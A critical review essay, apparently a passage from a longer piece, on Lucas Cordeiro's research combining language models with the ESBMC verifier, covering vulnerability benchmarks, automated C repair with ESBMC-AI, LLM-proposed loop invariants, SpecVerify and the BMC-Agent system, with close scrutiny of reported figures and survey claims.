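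Asking for secure code seems to help only a little. In a smaller experiment with 50 prompts and five models, explicit security instructions reduced the average vulnerability rate from 64.8% to 60.8%. Mistral Large improved by 12 percentage points, while Llama 3.3 got slightly worse. Tihanyi and colleagues argued in 2024 that such requests fail, but one of their examples is mistaken. The code they present as GPT-4's failed attempt to prevent an overflow is the standard correct check, if it runs before the addition.

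Blain and Noiseux chose their models partly for cost and left out stronger ones such as Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They expect the results to apply to the stronger models too, but didn't test this.

### SecureFalcon

ESBMC can take hours on a program with long nested loops, which is too slow for a tool that suggests code while someone types. Ferrag, Battah and colleagues (2023), in *SecureFalcon*, therefore trained a language model to recognise vulnerable code directly. SecureFalcon has 121 million parameters, which is small for a language model. It classifies a sample in about half a second but gives no counterexample or proof.

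The group trained it on the first FormAI dataset with ESBMC's labels, and on FalconVulnDB, which merges six public collections. They used the second set to add human-written code, as well as flaws that ESBMC can't detect, such as SQL injection, where an attacker puts database commands in a program's input.

SecureFalcon classified 94% of the FormAI test samples correctly, but 77% of those samples were vulnerable, so a program that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 77%. A random forest, a much simpler method, reached 91%. Ferrag and colleagues acknowledge that superficial patterns may be enough to do well on FormAI. On FalconVulnDB, SecureFalcon was 92% accurate when it also had to name the type of flaw, but 81% of the samples there had no known flaw. It found nearly all operating-system command injections but only 26% of the out-of-bounds writes, which are among the most dangerous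 errors in C.

The FormAI training data shortened ESBMC's label "NOT VULNERABLE up to bound k" to "NOT VULNERABLE", although ESBMC had unrolled each loop only once. A perfect score on FormAI would therefore mean that SecureFalcon had learned to reproduce the results of a 30-second search, including its failures to find vulnerabilities.

The training and test sets may also overlap. Together they contain 70,907 vulnerable samples, but FormAI has only 57,389 vulnerable programs, so some programs must appear more than once. If a program is in both sets, the model can recognise it without analysing it.

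Ferrag and colleagues also report that SecureFalcon beat ESBMC by 93.5% to 90% on 50 samples from FalconVulnDB. The difference is fewer than two samples, and 93.5% of 50 isn't a whole number. Some of the samples didn't compile, so ESBMC couldn't analyse them.

SecurityBERT, another model that Cordeiro helped to develop, classifies network traffic to detect attacks and doesn't verify anything.

### Comparing the methods on CASTLE

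A fairer comparison needs programs whose flaws are known without relying on ESBMC. Dubniczky, Horvát and colleagues (2025), in *CASTLE*, had security experts write 250 short C programs covering 25 types of flaw. For each type there are six programs with one flaw and four clean ones. The group, which includes Cordeiro, tested ESBMC and CBMC, ten language models and 13 static analysers, which examine source code without running it. These are some of the results:

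| Tool or model | Correct findings | False alarms | Clean programs passed (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESBMC | 53 | 32 | 91 |
| CBMC | 18 | 0 | 100 |
| CodeQL (static analyser) | 45 | 49 | 79 |
| Clang Analyzer (static analyser) | 13 | 2 | 99 |
| o3-mini (language model) | 126 | 73 | 60 |
| GPT-4o (language model) | 136 | 116 | 45 |
| DeepSeek R1 (language model) | 148 | 166 | 41 |

ESBMC found more flaws than any of the static analysers, even though it does not check for several types, such as SQL injection and hard-coded passwords. But it wrongly flagged nine of the 100 clean programs, which is direct evidence against the claim that it produces no false positives. Dubniczky and colleagues reported some of these cases to ESBMC's developers as bugs.

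They also combine the results into a single score, on which ESBMC ranks first among the conventional tools and o3-mini ranks first overall. The raw counts are more reliable, because the published scores don't match the scoring formula. For example, CBMC's 18 findings and 100 clean programs are worth at most 380 points, but its listed score is 536.

The language models found most of the flaws but also raised many false alarms. GPT-4o flagged 55 of the 100 clean programs. This makes another result from Blain and Noiseux less impressive. When they showed models flawed code that the same models had written, the models identified 70 of 89 cases. That experiment included no clean code, so a model that always reported a flaw would have scored 100%.

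CASTLE's programs average only 42 lines. When Dubniczky and colleagues merged programs without vulnerabilities into a file of more than 400 lines, the language models tended to raise false alarms, and most could not reliably find a single hidden vulnerability. This was a preliminary test of models available in early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

*Dynamic Intelligence Assessment* (2024), a related benchmark from an overlapping group of researchers, measures how closely a model's confidence matches its ability to solve a task.

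In *Vulnerability Detection*, a survey of both approaches, Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2025) use two small programs to show the different weaknesses of each. In one, a sum comes close to the largest value its variable can hold but never exceeds it. GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek R1 all reported an overflow, while ESBMC proved in 0.73 seconds that there was none. The other program contains a loop that runs a billion times. A language model can easily recognise that the program is harmless, but ESBMC needed 46 seconds for the first million passes, so unrolling the whole loop would take nearly 13 hours.

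## Combining language models with a verifier, and Cordeiro's case for it

Cordeiro's central claim is that language models and verifiers make up for each other's limits. A language model can write a patch or a proof hint in seconds but can't guarantee that it's right, so a verifier, which can't write either one, checks it against a precise property. How well the combination works depends on what the model proposes, because a wrong proof hint can't do the same harm as a wrong patch.

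### One repair with ESBMC-AI

ESBMC-AI is the group's tool for repairing C programs, an idea the group also calls "self-healing software". *A New Era in Software Security* (2025), by Tihanyi, Charalambous and colleagues, introduces it with a short C program that sets x to 77, stores the cube of x in y and then stores the square of y in z. All three variables are signed 32-bit integers. The value of y, 456,533, fits, but its square, about 208 billion, is far too large. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 about an overflow, it calculated the square as 208,598,234,889 and answered that this fits into 32 bits. They describe the multiplication as correct, but the true product is 208,422,380,089.

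ESBMC-AI works in a loop:

1. ESBMC checks the program. Here it reports an overflow in the calculation of z, with the values that lead to it.
2. ESBMC-AI puts the source code and this report into a prompt. Each type of error has its own template, written by experts, because a general request to fix the code works much less well.
3. The language model returns a new version of the program. In this case it changed y and z to a 64-bit type.
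4. ESBMC checks the new version. If it finds a violation, the new report goes into the next prompt. Otherwise the loop ends, as it did here after one attempt.

### How often the repairs worked

For a larger test, Tihanyi and colleagues took 50,000 programs from FormAI, the collection of C programs written by language models. ESBMC found violations in 31,801 of them, and GPT-4o wrote the repairs. The published success rates come from a sample of 1,337 patches, and at least three experts reviewed each one. These are the results after a single attempt:

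| Type of error | Patches | Successful | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array index too low | 182 | 174 | 96% |
| Buffer overflow in `fscanf` | 241 | 220 | 91% |
| Buffer overflow in `scanf` | 175 | 160 | 91% |
| Division by zero | 133 | 115 | 86% |
| NULL pointer | 229 | 184 | 80% |
| Overflow in addition | 73 | 52 | 71% |
| Memory never released | 187 | 91 | 49% |
| Array index too high | 117 | 48 | 41% |

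Overall, 78% of the patches succeeded. GPT-4o often responded to an index that was too high by adding 1 to a variable, which moved the limit from 80 to 81 and left the error in place. Repeating the loop once raised the success rate for addition overflows to 88%, because the first patch had often caused a new overflow elsewhere.

The main evidence that the verifier helps is a comparison with unaided repair. Without counterexamples, the models fixed about 31–37% of the errors, compared with 80–90% when they had ESBMC's output. A report that gives the faulty line should help, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the paper doesn't describe the sample behind the lower figure, and the higher figure leaves out the three weakest categories in the table.

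The check on each patch was also weak. ESBMC ran for at most ten seconds, unrolled each loop once and did not test whether the loop had finished, so a patch could pass even if the error still occurred on the second iteration. The researchers had first labelled the programs using the longer search from FormAI-v2. The `scanf` category may also include some of the doubtful overflow reports that ESBMC gives for reading a single integer.

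Later descriptions of this experiment are unreliable. The success rates come from the 1,337 patches, but the 2026 survey that Cordeiro co-wrote gives an 80% rate across all 50,000 programs. The survey also says that the researchers deliberately planted the errors, which were already in the generated code. It reports a rate of about 41% for deadlocks and data races, but the experiment did not cover those, and the 41% is the rate for array indexes that are too high. An early preprint, *A New Era in Software Security* (Tihanyi, Jain and colleagues, 2023), was already inconsistent about the sample, giving 50,000 programs in the abstract and "over 1,000" in the list of contributions.

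### A patch can pass the check and still be wrong

Suppose a function calculates an average as total/count and fails when count is 0. A language model might add `if (count == 0) return 0;`, which removes the violation. But the caller can no longer distinguish an average of zero from missing data, and the program may report a false measurement instead of stopping. ESBMC accepts the patch because no property specifies what the function should do.

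Human review is the main safeguard in the ESBMC-AI experiment, and it doesn't scale to automatic repair. Tihanyi and colleagues also measure how each patch changes the program's length and cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of independent paths through the code. Repairs to `fscanf` raised the average complexity from 4.6 to 5.6, as one extra `if` would. This measure could catch a patch that deletes half the program, but it might miss the faulty average function, which also gains only one `if`.

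They argue that comparing the old and new programs automatically is infeasible because program equivalence is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case. This is a weak reason to give up, because verification is undecidable too, and bounded model checking works around this by limiting the length of the runs it checks. ESBMC could check, up to some bound, that both versions return the same result for every input on which the original worked. CEG4N already makes a similar comparison between two versions of a neural network. This check would catch patches that break working behaviour, though someone would still have to specify what should happen when count is 0.

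The group's *Automated Repair of AI Code with Large Language Models and Formal Verification* (2024) applies the repair loop to neural network code. The researchers expanded NeuroCodeBench to about 81,000 programs through automatic mutation, which makes small changes to a program. ESBMC checked the programs for memory errors, such as out-of-bounds access and releasing the same memory twice, and a language model tried to repair the faulty ones. The researchers compared several ways of writing the prompt and also tested calling the model repeatedly. The study covers the memory errors that the group's experiments on quantised networks had left out. However, errors introduced by mutation may differ from those that programmers or language models make.

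### Loop invariants are a better fit

Invariants largely avoid the problem with patches, because the program and the property stay the same. The model only suggests a fact that might help with the proof. Take this loop, where n is any unsigned number:

```c
unsigned i = 0, s = 0;
while (i < n) { i = i + 1; s = s + 2; }
assert(s == 2 * i);
```

If the model outputs "s equals i", it is true at the start, when both are 0. But after one pass s is 2 and i is 1, so the checker rejects it. "s is even" stays true after every pass but is too weak to prove the assertion. "s equals 2i" is true at the start and stays true after each pass, because s + 2 equals 2(i + 1). The verifier can now replace the loop with arbitrary values of i and s that satisfy this equation, and the assertion follows without unrolling.

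Muhammad Pirzada, Giles Reger, Ahmed Bhayat and Cordeiro presented a method of this kind at the ASE conference in 2024. A language model proposes the invariants, a theorem prover checks them, and ESBMC analyses the resulting loop-free program. They report that the method verified many more programs with unbounded loops than ESBMC alone, including some that the established verifiers SeaHorn and VeriAbs could not handle. If the prover and the translation are correct, a bad suggestion from the language model wastes time but can't produce a false proof.

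Haoze Wu, Clark Barrett and Nina Narodytska developed Lemur independently of Cordeiro's group, and its results support his claim. It uses a language model to suggest intermediate claims that would make a proof easier, then a verifier to check them. Lemur solved 107 tasks on one benchmark, compared with 68 for ESBMC alone. On a second set of 47 harder tasks, Lemur solved 25 and ESBMC solved one, though the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary programs.

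FuSeBMC-AI uses machine learning more modestly, to predict which settings of the test generator FuSeBMC will suit a given program. Its predictors are support vector machines and small neural networks, not language models, and they beat the default settings only in some cases.

### SpecVerify and the missing specification

A language model could also write the properties that the verifier checks. In SpecVerify, Weiqi Wang, Marie Farrell, Cordeiro and Liping Zhao had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate English requirements into assertions, which ESBMC then checked against the program. SpecVerify correctly verified or refuted 46.5% of the requirements for nine control systems, about as many as NASA's CoCoSim tool, and raised fewer false alarms.

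This is useful as a first demonstration, but a tool that fails on more than half of the requirements still needs an expert to check its work, even with a verifier. If the model turns "the alarm must sound within two seconds" into an assertion about three seconds, ESBMC can prove the assertion even though the system breaks the requirement.

Four researchers from Manchester wrote the SpecVerify paper. The nine systems come from a set of challenge problems that Lockheed Martin had published years earlier for testing verification tools. Using these problems shows that SpecVerify can handle realistic examples, but not that the company took part or has adopted the tool. The 2026 survey therefore overstates the evidence when it describes SpecVerify as a collaboration with Lockheed Martin and a "defense industrial deployment".

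### The 4/δ bound

All of these loops may need several attempts, and Cordeiro and his co-authors have tried to predict how many. Their theorem divides the process into four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding invariants and solving the final formula. Each stage repeats until it succeeds, and then the next one begins.

If an attempt at stage i succeeds with probability pᵢ, independently of earlier attempts, the stage takes 1/pᵢ attempts on average. When every pᵢ is at least δ, the expected total is

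1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + 1/p₃ + 1/p₄ ≤ 4/δ

If the success probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25, the expected total is about 8.4 attempts. The smallest probability is 0.25, so the bound is 4/0.25, or 16. The theorem also implies that the process eventually finishes with probability 1, although a given run may take longer than the average.

The mathematics is simple and correct, but the assumption is doubtful. A model may generate the same wrong invariant for a loop on every attempt. If it finds the invariant on the first attempt for half of all programs and never finds it for the other half, its measured success rate is 50%. That rate implies an average of two attempts, but half of the runs will never finish. For those programs the probability of success is zero, so the theorem does not apply. The final stage has the same problem if the property is false or the solver always runs out of memory.

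In the 90,000 trials that accompany the theorem, every run reached verification, and the average closely matched the prediction. Simulated runs with fixed probabilities would produce this result, but it would be very surprising from a real model working on difficult programs. In practice, a system should limit the number of attempts and change the prompt or the model when the same error returns.

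### Agents that direct the verifier

BMC-Agent gives the language model a larger role. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) summarise its principle in *Agentic Model Checking* as "agents propose, solvers verify". BMC-Agent checks one function at a time, because the formula for a large program quickly becomes too big. Agents based on Claude Sonnet infer what each function requires from its callers and what it guarantees. They replace some of the functions it calls with stand-ins that can return anything the inferred guarantee allows, then choose which checks to run and how far to search. The bounded model checker CBMC is the default for C, and ESBMC is an alternative.

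If an inferred condition is too loose, the checker can return a counterexample that could never happen in the real program. BMC-Agent checks whether real callers can produce it and tries to reproduce the fault in a compiled program. Another agent then judges whether it could occur in the deployed system. If not, the agents may tighten the condition, which can hide a real bug. Suppose a function divides by n and the counterexample has n = 0. Requiring n ≠ 0 makes the counterexample disappear even if some caller passes 0. BMC-Agent therefore uses the solver to check the new condition at the call sites it has found. During one analysis of 600 functions, it rejected 95 such changes.

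BMC-Agent's results are the strongest evidence so far that combining a language model with a verifier works on real software. On 29 Linux driver tasks that each contain a reachable error, BMC-Agent found 18 errors with CBMC, while CBMC alone found 10. With ESBMC it found 15, while ESBMC alone found 10. On 27 tasks small enough for CBMC to handle alone, BMC-Agent gave no advantage over CBMC.

The researchers also sent 42 proposed fixes to the Linux developers, who had merged 14 by 23 November 2026. Most of these correct power-management and clean-up code. The maintainers reviewed the patches independently, so their decisions are better evidence than a benchmark score. Sun and colleagues confirmed 68 defects in eleven other projects by reading the code. The maintainers of jq, a widely used tool for processing data, published security advisories for two of these defects.

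Still, "solvers verify" overstates the solver's role. The solver decides each formula rigorously, but the language model has considerable influence over what goes into the formula and which results reach the user. BMC-Agent reported 43 candidate bugs in VibeOS, a small operating system written largely with language models, and the researchers confirmed only 21 of them. In a test on 47 functions, removing the agent that judges realism reduced the number of confirmed bugs from 11 to one.

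The 2026 survey claims that Cordeiro's group built an agentic model checker first. It cites a commit, or saved code change, from late April 2026 in a repository called NVIDIA-OpenSMA, three to four weeks before the first version of *Agentic Model Checking* appeared. But the commit's title mentions only "verification harnesses", files that prepare code for checking, which need not involve an agent. The repository is also in Cordeiro's own GitHub account, so it doesn't establish that Nvidia deployed anything. Lemur and ESBMC-AI had combined language models with verifiers since 2023, so a lead of a few weeks in 2026 seems unimportant.

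The supposed rivals have since worked together on *Agentic Model Checking*. The survey listed four authors for the paper, not including Cordeiro, but he is a co-author of the version from 26 November 2026. The lead author, Youcheng Sun, had also worked with him at Manchester on the ESBMC-AI preprint.

### What Cordeiro means by trustworthy AI

Cordeiro begins his argument for verification with the cost of ordinary software errors. In the talk *Building Trustworthy Software and AI Systems* (2024), he cites an estimate that poor software quality cost US companies $2.41 trillion in 2022, though verification could prevent only part of that loss. His postgraduate course defines trustworthiness by five attributes, which the ESBMC README lists as reliability, availability, safety, resilience and security.

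These attributes apply as much to a database as to an AI system. This makes his approach practical, because engineers can turn many of them into properties of code. But it also means the definition omits much of what people usually want from a language model, such as honest answers or a correct understanding of the user's intentions. For example, a proof that the model's code never writes outside an array does not show that its advice is sound.

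The survey proposes that future AI agents call ESBMC as one of several tools. A planning agent would divide a task into smaller ones, run tests or proofs, and use the results to decide what to do next. The survey warns that such an agent must account for the limits of each verdict. An agent that treats "no violation up to k" as a full proof would make the system less trustworthy while making it appear more so.

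The survey also describes several unsolved problems. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, while safety standards for aircraft and cars call for tools that behave consistently. This seems manageable for patches and invariants, because engineers can save a successful proposal and repeat the check without the model. Scale is a harder problem, although BMC-Agent's function-by-function method is a plausible approach.

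Incomplete specifications are the most serious of these problems, because the verifier gives no warning when a requirement is missing. Using the same language model to write both the code and the assertions could make this worse. For example, the model may omit the case of an empty list from both, and ESBMC will then correctly report that the code satisfies its specification.
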